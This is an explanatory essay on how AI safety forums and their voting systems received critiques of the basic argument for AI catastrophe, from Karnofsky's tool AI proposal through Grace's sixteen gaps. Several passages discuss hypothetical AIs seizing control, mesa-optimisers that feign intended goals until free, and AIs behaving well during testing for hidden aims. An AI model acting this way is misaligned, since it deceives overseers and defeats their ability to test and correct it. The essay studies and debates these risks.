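# How AI safety forums received their own members' objections to the basic case for AI catastrophe

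## The argument, the forums and how their votes work

The basic case for AI catastrophe is that if anyone built machines far more capable than people, those machines would probably take control of the future and leave it worthless by human standards. Much of the debate has taken place on three linked web forums: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of their regular readers find the argument convincing, and some of those readers have published detailed objections to it. One of the most extensive is a list of sixteen gaps in the argument by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. She published it in August 2022 and posted it to LessWrong that October.

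The forums keep an unusually full record of how a community treats doubts about its central worry. Every post has a score, the comment threads are public, and once a year users vote on which older posts have held up. The record is easy to misread, though, because a score does not show how many people upvoted a post or whether they agreed with it.

### The basic case

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the argument in three steps before listing its holes ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future). First, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they tend to bring about some outcome. Second, the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, such systems would be able to take the future from humans, either quickly or by gradually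 gathering power and resources. The second step relies on convergent instrumental goals. Whatever a system's ultimate goal is, energy and control will usually help to achieve it, so systems with quite different goals have reason to fight over the same things. Grace's example is one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two are still rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

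Grace used "gap" to mean a missing step in the argument. She thought that some of the gaps could probably be filled, and that writers she had not read might already have filled them. Her list is therefore weaker than a claim that the conclusion is false. Someone can rebut it by supplying the missing steps, and a reader can admire it and still be as worried as before.

### Three forums and the traffic between them

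Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the chief proponents of the basic case, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his essays on how to reason well. The site's lead moderator writes in the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* that the site's purpose is to improve human reasoning, and adds in a footnote that one of Yudkowsky's ulterior motives was to help people think about AI. AI has since become the dominant subject on the site. A commenter on the guide warned that newcomers would find that most posts were about AI, regardless of what they had read on the welcome page.

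The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller site for researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to pursue what people want. The LessWrong team built it and opened it in October 2018 after two months of public testing, according to *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works. By 2021 the forum had between 50 and 100 full members, and its *Welcome & FAQ!* names DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI among the organisations they came from. According to the same page, the forum exists foremost because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Members could still dispute how the danger arises or how large it is, but the forum's founders had already judged it serious.

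The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AI competes there with causes such as animal welfare and pandemic prevention, so some readers of a post about AI care mainly about other causes.

Anything a member publishes on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, because the two share a database. LessWrong posts and comments appear on the Alignment Forum only if a member promotes them, and the Alignment Forum keeps its own scores. The EA Forum has its own database, and in 2022 its developers added an option for authors to copy a post to or from LessWrong, with a separate comment thread on each site. Grace's list is on the EA Forum under a slightly different title, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*. The same text can therefore have several scores and sets of replies, and a judgement about "the forums" may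 be true of only one forum.

### Karma and agreement votes

Karma is the net score of a post or comment. LessWrong asks its readers to vote up what they want to see more of and to vote down what they want to see less of, and higher-scoring posts stay longer near the top of the front page. The points that a user's writing collects also add up to that user's own karma, which sets the weight of his or her votes. One click casts a normal vote, and holding the button down casts a strong one. The scale that jimrandomh and other LessWrong users wrote up has sixteen steps for strong votes, of which these are a selection:

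| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the same figures for that site.

Users have argued about this weighting for years. A commenter under LessWrong's page on *Vote strength* recalled that it was partly meant to stop bursts of new users from overwhelming the site and its culture. On the EA Forum, critics see the same effect as a fault. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that weighted votes deepen groupthink because a fairly small group can decide which threads everyone else sees. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts but could already cast strong votes worth 5 points, and was close to 6. Another user, commenting on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, was alarmed that insiders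 might have sixteen times an outsider's voting power. That ratio was theoretical on the EA Forum, where, according to another commenter, nobody had reached 25,000 karma. If so, the strongest vote was worth 9 points on the published scale, which is still a large ratio of nine to one. In the discussion *Vote power should scale with karma*, one participant reported that a couple of heavy downvotes can sink a reasonable comment on animal welfare, while another credited scaled votes with keeping moderation sustainable.

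Both sides can be right about this, because the users with the most influence over what the forum promotes are those whose earlier writing other members liked. This protects both the forum's standards and its consensus. An objection that veterans respect will score higher than it would if every vote counted equally, and one that appeals mainly to newcomers will score lower.

Until 2022 a single vote on a comment usually had to express both "this is worth reading" and "this is right". By late June of that year LessWrong had added separate agree and disagree buttons to all new comment threads. david_reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?*, proposed the same for the EA Forum, to separate agreement with a claim from appreciation of the contribution. The EA Forum added the buttons within months. Agreement votes do not affect the author's karma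 or the comment's position on the page. They are weighted, however, and early on one user saw a single vote bring a comment's agreement score to −10.

The new buttons were of limited help. Some users found them confusing or tiring. Others wrote that they could hardly imagine wanting to promote a comment they strongly disagreed with, so their two votes would nearly always match. The buttons also apply only to comments, so readers could mark a reply to Grace's list as right or wrong but had to write something to disagree with the list itself.

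### Curation and the annual Review

LessWrong's moderators draw attention to posts by curating about three a week. Each curated post gets a star and a place near the top of the front page, and is emailed to subscribers (more than 30,000 of them by January 2025). The EA Forum adopted the practice in 2022, and one staff member made the final choice. Her stated reasons for curating a post included that readers had overlooked it or that it had prompted a worthwhile conversation. An editor who curates an objection therefore thinks people should read it, but may not accept it.

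The annual Review is slower. Users look back at posts that are at least a year old and vote on which of them proved valuable. The Review that covered Grace's list ran from December 2023 to January 2024, on the timetable in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*:

1. In two weeks of preliminary voting, users picked out posts for consideration. A post needed two votes to go further.
2. For four weeks users wrote reviews, which are special comments on whether a post's claims are accurate and what it changed in the reviewer's thinking. A post needed at least one.
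3. In two weeks of final voting, users scored the posts that remained.

Of the 5,330 posts from 2022, 579 entered the nominations phase, 363 went on to the review phase and 168 reached the final vote, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*.

In the final vote, a user can give a post +1 for good, +4 for important or +9 for extremely important, and can also vote against it. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of 1 uses 1 point, a vote of 4 uses 10 and a vote of 9 uses 45. A voter who gives +9 to four posts, +4 to twenty and +1 to sixty uses 4 × 45 + 20 × 10 + 60 × 1 = 440 points. A fifth +9 raises this to 485. A sixth raises it to 530, which is over the limit, so the system scales down all of that voter's votes. Because stronger votes use more points for each unit they add, a voter can add more to the totals by giving weaker votes to more posts. Eleven votes of +9 use 495 points and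 add 99 to the totals, while fifty votes of +4 use 500 and add 200.

The budget hardly limits most voters. The 333 voters in the 2022 Review cast 5,007 votes, about fifteen each on average, and someone with fifteen votes would have to mark at least eleven of them +9 to exceed the budget. A commenter under *Are we full of bullshit?*, a post about a later Review, also complained that 500 points is more than most voters could use. A +9 from someone who casts few votes therefore shows enthusiasm more than sacrifice, since that voter has points to spare.

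The electorate is also small and experienced. Only accounts that existed before January 2022 could vote, which excluded everyone who joined after ChatGPT's release that November. The 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma cast 56 per cent of the votes. The site prominently displays the fifty highest-placed posts. The results table numbers places from zero, so the winner is number 0.

The Review allows some dissent. In the comments on the 2022 announcement, the organisers debated whether a post with only negative preliminary votes should advance to the review phase. One of them argued that it should, since people ignore most posts they dislike and vote down only those whose influence they think is harmful. In *Voting results for the 2024 Review*, the organisers thanked Zack Davis for being the reviewer readers disagreed with most.

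### What a high score can mean

Readers may vote up a critical post because they agree with it, or because they think it mistaken but useful, for instance because it states a common doubt clearly enough for others to answer. Some readers vote to reward courtesy, which is easy when the conclusion poses no threat. Others vote because of the author, whose name and record most regulars already know.

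Different patterns of voting can also produce the same score. Suppose that every voter on a post has 1,000 karma and that the post stands at 60, leaving aside the author's own automatic upvote. That score could come from thirty normal upvotes, ten strong upvotes, or, if members disagreed about the post, fifteen strong upvotes and five strong downvotes. A count of the voters would help to tell these cases apart, but it would not reveal anybody's reasons. Scores from different years are also hard to compare. *Revisiting the karma system* was right that totals inflate as more users acquire heavy votes, so a score of 60 was harder to reach in 2018 than in 2024.

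The replies, the agreement votes on those replies, and the reviews written a year or more later are better evidence of people's reasons.

### Insiders, external critics and the fates of an objection

An insider, in this report, is a critic who was already working in the AI safety community, or regularly taking part in it, when the criticism appeared. Grace is a clear example. External critics did neither, and their writing usually reached the forums through a link or in someone else's rebuttal.

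That difference in route affects how an objection is received before anyone weighs the argument. LessWrong's moderators check first submissions from new users, and the *New User's Guide* says that standards are particularly high for newcomers who write about AI, who should know the earlier discussion and build on it or show where it fails. This is a sensible way to avoid repetition, and the guide welcomes challenges to common views that meet these standards. But it also means an insider's objection is written in the forum's usual style with the right references, while an outsider's is often posted with an opponent's commentary. A gap between their scores could reflect the quality of the arguments or only the way they reached the forum.

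Some people fit neither description well. An academic may know the literature well but post only twice in ten years, and a newcomer may become a regular because of the criticism in question. Membership of the Alignment Forum is too narrow a test, since its rules require more than working on alignment professionally. The fairest rule is to judge critics by their standing on the day they published and to admit the doubtful cases.

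An objection can then have one of four outcomes. It is absorbed if proponents restated the standard case to accommodate it, whether or not they credited the critic. It is answered if a reply addressed it directly, even if the reply was poor. It is open if informed people still dispute it or the answer to it. It is forgotten if later writing neither cites nor addresses it. This outcome is the hardest to establish, because people can keep using an idea in their arguments long after they stop linking to the post it came from.

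## Objections on the forums before 2022

Lists of doubts about the basic case had been appearing on these forums for ten years before Grace's. In an early example, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, did not recommend giving money to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Karnofsky counts as an external critic because he held no position in the field, but he was unusually well prepared. Since 2007 he had known people who worried about AI, and he had read most of Yudkowsky's essays. He posted the critique himself, after the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had reviewed a draft.

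### Karnofsky's objections and the idea of tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, reconstructed the institute's argument in steps similar to those of the basic case. Someone builds an AI far more intelligent than people. The AI maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Nobody can stop it from reshaping the world to raise that score, so the function needs to match what humans want. Like Grace, Karnofsky thought the argument skipped important steps. He also thought it was too vague to refute outright.

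One of Karnofsky's objections was to the institute's plan to work out a theory of "Friendly" goals and build an AI that had them. Even supposing that the institute had such a design and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. The proof of safety could contain a mistake, or the designers could have proved the wrong thing. The AI could also have good goals but a faulty picture of the world, and this might not come to light until the AI had already changed a great deal. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them along the way. A reader who accepts this objection should be more worried by the basic case, unless there is something safer to build.

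Karnofsky thought that advanced AI could be built as a tool rather than an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, is a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the user the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick anyone into taking a particular road. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from whatever follows it, so they can choose to write a tool. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default, because most software already did, and he complained that the institute had published practically nothing on why it would not.

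The institute had discussed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, but it generally pictured them as agents locked in a box. Karnofsky's tool would have no desire to get out of the box, since it would have no desires. Supporters of the institute had given him several reasons to expect agents anyway, and he answered each of them:

- An AI that rewrites its own code might turn into an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and still be a tool at the end.
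- A tool might do something dangerous to gather the data it needed. He replied that it could work from a fixed set of data and tell its users if more would help.
- People might build agents in order to outrun their rivals. He granted that they might, but doubted that anyone so reckless would stop to apply a theory of Friendliness. Security measures against launching such agents seemed to him a better defence.

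His remaining main objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. If specialised programs kept improving instead, they might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He added that programmers often cannot tell a program's intelligence from its helpfulness. As far as he knew, the makers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could judge its intelligence only by how well it served people. Good behaviour might therefore come with competence, without a separate theory.

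Karnofsky also mentioned some doubts that he thought others had already discussed enough. Advanced AI might be a long way off, or less powerful than the institute supposed. Even a very powerful AI with bad goals might prefer to bargain with humans. As a comparison, he noted that people have failed to get rid of mosquitoes in many places where they would like to, and he could imagine people preferring an honest trade with mosquitoes if one were possible. He said he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been the only objections.

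### The institute's replies and Karnofsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, thanked Karnofsky for a detailed and well-meant critique, then argued that tool AI was much less simple than it sounded. Just as Google Maps does not score every possible route, an AI looking for a cure for a disease could not score every possible plan. It would have to search selectively, so its suggestions would depend on the quirks of the search as well as on the user's wishes. It would also have to understand those wishes, predict the effects of a plan and explain the plan to a human. These are hard problems, and Yudkowsky thought researchers would need much the same skills to solve them for a tool as for an agent.

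Yudkowsky's best examples were about the difficulty of explaining an AI's advice. If a chess computer tells you to move a pawn and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence that it says will make a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check even how the protein will fold. A designer could instruct the AI to choose plans that people will understand, but the AI would then be choosing what to tell people by how it affects them. Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a commenter, in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI truthfully predicts that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

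Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally advises people rather than acting on its own. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People tend to notice only the programs that require their input. Getting human approval often takes more time or effort than it is worth. This point bears more directly on Karnofsky's forecast than the warnings about explanation do, because it means people would have reasons to replace tools with agents even if tools were perfectly safe.

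The two men continued in the comments, where Karnofsky tried to make his proposal precise. He took AIXI, an idealised AI that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined in equations, and suggested a program that would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but contain no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, then implement them by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's equations refer only to its own sensory inputs, so nobody could use them to state a goal about the outside world. Nobody could simply print AIXI's thoughts either, because it might represent the world in any way. He added that to answer questions about effects, an AI must know which effects people care about. An AI that did not know that people value music might offer a plan for freeing up computer storage without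 mentioning that the plan would erase everyone's music collections.

Karnofsky accepted that these difficulties were real but said ordinary developers had overcome similar ones. Google Maps works differently from human thought, yet its interface makes its predictions understandable, and he asked why advanced AI should be different. Yudkowsky distrusted the analogy. He wrote that the winning program in a contest to predict film ratings for Netflix had blended 107 algorithms, and that people would struggle to say why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its engineers had good ways to see what it was doing. He asked for real examples in which the tool approach to development had failed, and the exchange ended without agreement.

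Muehlhauser had conceded before publication that some of Karnofsky's complaints were right and that the institute had not clearly answered the others, including the one about tools, in print. In a longer reply on 10 July 2012, he added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. He also denied that the institute's case needed a sudden jump in ability. He argued that it needed only the claims that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people like, and that early research could improve the odds. This argument differed from the one Karnofsky had reconstructed and needed weaker assumptions.

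Four years later Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, said he had gone from sceptic to advocate. By then he was helping to direct grants at the Open Philanthropy Project, and his new view was a major reason for its decision to fund work on AI risk. He explained why he had changed his mind at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that AI experts ignored the institute because they had good counterarguments, probably something like his own distinction between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he got the impression that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the question, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book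 *Superintelligence* was then received far better than Karnofsky expected, and he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument against it.

That is a weak reason to abandon the distinction, since an argument can be sound even if no expert has thought of it. His technical reasons were better. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for successful actions, seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, seemed to make a system's reasoning very hard to read, so he could no longer count on the transparency that made tools attractive. Even so, he did not reject the tool approach, and said only that he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. The forums had answered his objection, but the evidence that persuaded him came largely from elsewhere.

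### Shah on coherence and goals

Karnofsky had complained that the institute simply assumed an AI with a utility function. Some readers thought that mathematics justified the assumption. Results known as coherence arguments show that an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would certainly do better in at least one situation. A highly intelligent AI would presumably avoid needless losses, so it would look like a maximiser of some utility function. It then seems easy to conclude that the AI would pursue a goal at humanity's expense.

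In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, showed in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function may depend on everything the agent does and not only on the final outcome.

Take an agent that starts with an apple and 10 dollars. It pays a dollar to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the apple it had at the start. This is the standard example of incoherent behaviour. No utility function that looks only at the final fruit and money, and that prefers more money to less, can explain it, because the agent could have kept its apple and all 10 dollars. But suppose that the function scores whole histories:

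| What the agent does | What it has at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no swaps | Apple, 10 dollars | 0 |
| Makes one swap and stops | Banana, 9 dollars | 0 |
| Makes two swaps and stops | Cherry, 8 dollars | 0 |
| Makes all three swaps | Apple, 7 dollars | 1 |

The agent that throws away 3 dollars now gets the highest possible score. A similar function can be built for any agent. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* a possible next action. Define *U*(*h*, *a*) as 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and as 0 otherwise. Whatever the agent does, it scores 1, the maximum, at every step. This is true even of a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' 2021 reference page *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes, with credit to Shah, that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour, because the agent could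 have a utility function that ranks that history first.

A utility function built this way cannot predict behaviour, because one must know the behaviour before writing the function. It also gives the agent no reason to gather energy or disempower anybody. One therefore cannot use the coherence arguments to distinguish the dangerous AI of the basic case from the twitching robot without a further premise about what the AI cares about.

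Most of the replies tried to supply that premise. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Other readers proposed counting only utility functions over states of the world, which rules out the fruit trick. Some appealed to simplicity, because a real machine cannot store a separate instruction for every possible history and will probably follow some compact rule. Shah could accept much of this. He claimed that the theorems do not imply danger by themselves, and each of these replies adds an assumption to them. A defender of the basic case has to argue for that assumption, for instance by showing that training or commercial pressure tends to produce AIs that care about states of the world.

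One of the replies came from Grace (2021), who later wrote the sixteen gaps. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, she argued that the old reasoning could survive in a weaker form. If a system wastes resources by its own standards, both the system and the people who use it have a reason to make it more coherent. This would create pressure towards goals without guaranteeing them. LessWrong's editors curated the essay, and Grace and Shah debated it at length in the comments. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, answered that she had strengthened the wrong part of the argument. He reasoned that if every behaviour counts as maximising something, a better reason to expect maximisers is no reason to expect the kind of goal-directedness that people fear.

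Shah's narrow point has held up. Since then, in careful versions of the standard case, the reason given for expecting AI to be goal-directed has usually been economic incentives or how developers train it. The larger question of whether coherence pushes AI towards dangerous goals was still open in 2023, when another post denied that coherence theorems of the required kind exist.

### Ngo's six arguments

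Ngo had published his own critique in January 2019, after a conference on advanced AI at which he noticed that people who agreed on the importance of AI safety had very different reasons for it. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* he separated six, any of which a person could believe while rejecting the others:

1. A superintelligent AI will maximise some utility function, and nobody can write down one that captures human values. This is close to the basic case.
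2. Even if people knew exactly which goal they wanted an AI to have, they would not know how to give it that goal.
3. Developers will probably build advanced AI with methods like today's, and those methods do not reliably produce systems that do what people intend.
4. Humans themselves may not be safe. People who gain vast new powers, or who face situations unlike any before, may act on their values in terrible ways.
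5. People may misuse AI deliberately, or use it to develop other destructive technologies.
6. AI will have enormous effects of some kind, so it is worth trying to influence them.

People who accept different arguments may favor different work. Someone persuaded by the fifth might care most about security and law, which would do little about the second. One argument can also fail without the others failing. Shah's construction, for example, weakens the first but not the sixth. A reader who meets an objection to one argument can therefore switch to another without noticing, and two people can argue at length about "the" case for AI risk while defending different claims.

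Several independent arguments normally make a conclusion more likely, but Ngo worried that a community that keeps its conclusion while changing its reasons may be protecting a belief it holds on other grounds. His worry is fair, though the change also has an innocent explanation. The people who made the early arguments had to guess what advanced AI would look like, and by 2019 their successors had real machine-learning systems to think about.

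In the best-known response, Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, added to the list by arguing that a good future may depend on hard philosophical questions that neither people nor their AIs know how to answer. Ngo later tried to address some of the objections himself. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he rebuilt the case as an argument about a "second species": people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own, the goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will end up in control. This argument has the same structure as the basic case, but Ngo defended the step about goals by discussing how people are likely to train AI, and he put little weight on theorems about rational choice.

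### Grace and Garfinkel on sudden progress

Grace raised Karnofsky's doubt about a sudden jump again in February 2018, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published on the AI Impacts site. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do.) She defined a discontinuity as an advance far above the existing trend, and measured its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Large discontinuities have been rare in technology, so she asked whether anyone had given a good reason to expect one around AGI. She examined about a dozen arguments and found none convincing, although she called the question open.

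The most familiar of these arguments is based on human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, but humans have transformed the planet, so a modest improvement in an AI might also have enormous effects. Grace answered that evolution was not directed at producing creatures that build cities. If natural selection began to favour the relevant abilities only late, progress would look sudden even though each step was small. But AI developers are aiming at useful intelligence throughout, so they should pick up the easy gains early. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument in an essay on takeoff speeds the same month.

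Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and he and Christiano were still debating the matter at length on LessWrong in late 2021. AI Impacts had searched for historical cases of large jumps, and in 2020 it reported ten events that each produced more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, on at least one measure. This shows that large jumps happen, but it does not establish whether AI will have one.

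Ben Garfinkel, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how much of the case would remain without a jump in AI capabilities. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London, he accepted that AI might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, but argued that this didn't mean people could do much about it in advance. Someone in the eighteenth century who foresaw the importance of steam power would still have had little idea how to improve its long-term effects. To justify urgent work, people needed a reason to think that early choices would have lasting effects, and the usual reason was the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI.

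Garfinkel examined that risk in a long interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in July 2020. He criticised the classic arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which he thought depended heavily on sudden progress. If AI improves gradually, he argued, people will see weaker systems misbehave and can correct them before the stakes become extreme. He also doubted that developers would perfect an AI's abilities before discovering that its goals were wrong. For example, a cleaning robot that smashes vases to reach the dust does its job badly, so it won't sell widely until its makers fix the problem. Finally, he objected to inferring danger from the fact that most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power. Engineers do not pick goals at random, so the proportion of bad goals among all conceivable ones is weak evidence about the goals they will produce.

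The cleaning robot example is a good answer to worries about a visibly incompetent AI. It is less reassuring about an AI that behaves well during testing because doing so serves some other aim. The makers of such an AI would see nothing to fix. Gradual progress helps only if early failures resemble later ones.

Many researchers could reply that they no longer relied on the classic arguments. Christiano, for example, had described in 2019 how people might lose control gradually by handing more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured targets. Garfinkel knew about the newer arguments but complained that few people had worked them out in comparable detail. He still favoured more effort on AI safety than the world was then making. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy made the case more fully in a long report on power-seeking AI. He divided the case into separate premises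 and put a probability on each, and his argument did not require a sudden jump.

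## The sixteen gaps in Grace's list of 2022

Grace's list followed an argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both accepted much of the basic case. In June 2022, Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). He put most weight on the claim that people must get alignment right on the first try with a dangerously capable system, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Later that month Christiano, who by then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied with numbered lists of his agreements and disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI might well take control from humanity permanently, but he thought researchers could learn much more from weaker systems than Yudkowsky believed.

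At the start of *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky told readers that they should already understand the argument about convergent instrumental goals, and that anyone who did not needed another introduction. Grace's list, published less than three months later, went back over the introductory argument.

### How Grace set up the list

Grace pieced together the basic case from countless conversations in the AI risk community and from general reading. By "superhuman" she meant only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Under each of the three steps she gave the usual reasons for believing it:

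- AI will be goal-directed because such systems are useful, because machine learning may produce them by accident, and because coherence arguments suggest that a slightly goal-directed system will become more so.
- Its goals will be bad because nobody knows how to specify a safe one, while it is easy to find goals that are useful for a time and then deadly, such as maximising a company's revenue. Training may also give an AI a different goal from the one its makers chose.
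- AI will take over because it could destroy humanity quickly, by inventing technology, scheming or improving itself, or because its greater intelligence would win it a growing share of power and resources. The argument needs only one of these to be true.

AI Impacts (2022) billed the post as sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument, but Grace described it more modestly, as a list of objections that had occurred to her, written without a literature review. She meant it as a step towards a set of reference pages on the arguments for AI risk and the replies to them. Her colleagues had just begun a bibliography, AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022), and she hoped to read other people's arguments later. The list is therefore best read as evidence of what a well-informed insider still found unconvincing after years of hearing the case.

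After each gap, Grace sketched what the world might look like if the gap mattered. The sketches make abstract doubts easier to picture and give people something to compare with events. But they are weak tests, because many describe a world much like the present one with better software. The world would also look like that if the basic case were right, until the AIs were strong enough to take over.

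### Would AI be goal-directed in the dangerous sense?

Grace's first gap is an ambiguity in "goal-directed". The second step of the basic case works well for a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever it believes will maximise a particular utility function. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could affect its score, so a large class of goals becomes deadly. But the reasons for expecting goal-directed AI may only support expecting AI that is goal-directed in a weaker sense.

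No physical machine can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. Grace imagined a spectrum of "pseudo-agents", which push towards a goal without being perfect maximisers. It starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat that also controls the windows and, much further along, a system that would fund research or build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. People are somewhere in between, and she thought they were close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

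She proposed that many useful systems could be less like maximisers than people are. These weak pseudo-agents make an outcome much more likely, but they do not search for new ways to bring it about or try to make themselves more consistent. She pictured a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north if it is in the hallway, or raising its hands to its waist if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. With enough such rules, the robot could reliably tidy a house, although no part of it would work out how to get houses tidied. It would have no reason to improve itself unless one of its reflexes happened to lead it to think about self-improvement.

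Companies want goal-directed AI because they can give it an objective and leave the planning to it, and a weak pseudo-agent does this less well than a maximiser would. But if maximisers are as hard to control as the basic case supposes, they will also cause smaller accidents long before they cause a catastrophe, and customers will dislike those. Grace expected the market to settle on the amount of agency that gets users most of what they want with tolerable side effects. As minor evidence, she observed that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She granted that the amount of agency the market settled on would probably be too much for society as a whole, since some of the harm would fall on people other than the users.

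The weakest part of this is the robot's reliability. Grace herself says we shouldn't expect a reflex machine to keep pursuing its goal in unfamiliar circumstances, and much of what customers would pay for is the ability to cope with those. This objection weakens the robot example more than the incentive argument, because a system can be flexible and still pass up many opportunities.

Grace also qualified her 2021 essay, in which she had argued that incoherent systems face pressure to become coherent. Imagine a creature that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it prefers oranges to pears even though pears beat apples, which beat bananas, which equal oranges, so it decides to rate oranges and pears equally. Its preferences still run in a circle, because apples beat bananas, which equal oranges, which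 equal pears, which beat apples. A system may therefore try to become more coherent and fail. Grace guessed that such failures would be rarer than successes, but she did not know.

If this gap matters, there will be AIs that trade shares, direct traffic or try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They will plan and forecast, but they will behave like someone doing a job. They will not invent ways to manipulate everybody's brains, because their makers did not design them to do that.

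The second gap is that even if something pushes AI towards goal-directedness, it may not push far enough to cause disaster. Nobody had measured the strength of the push or the minimum goal-directedness that disaster requires. Grace sketches a world where most demand is for systems like the language model GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to change the world. A few systems in that world are at least as agentic as people, but they are a small part of the economy.

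### Would its goals be bad?

The next gaps concern how closely an AI's values must match human ones. Grace noted that people's values differ and would probably still differ after unlimited reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. "Human values" therefore cover a region of possible values, and an AI whose values fell inside it might produce a future no worse than one controlled by other people. A larger region around it contains values that society can keep in check with incentives, as it does with most cruel people. Grace expected this larger region to shrink as creatures become more capable.

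An argument for doom therefore has to show that the likely errors are too large, not just that perfect alignment is impossible. In a footnote, though, Grace conceded that the margin for error need not be the same in every direction, and that in some directions there might be none. If so, an AI could match people on nearly everything and still be catastrophic because of one thing it got wrong.

Her fourth gap is about the size of *d*, her name for the distance between the goals people train an AI to have and the goals it ends up with. She knew of two things that make *d* larger. Training uses a finite number of examples, so the AI learns an approximation. Training might also produce a misaligned mesa-optimiser, a system with goals of its own that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act. In that case *d* could be almost any size. Without such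 systems, Grace thought it plausible that *d* would be very small, because people also learn many of their values from examples and their errors should be on a similar scale, and because developers could reduce an AI's errors by giving it more data. She could not describe a utility function that was close enough to a human one to come out of training and was still an absolute disaster. She asked whether it would have a slightly different idea of justice, or value satisfaction a little too much compared with joy.

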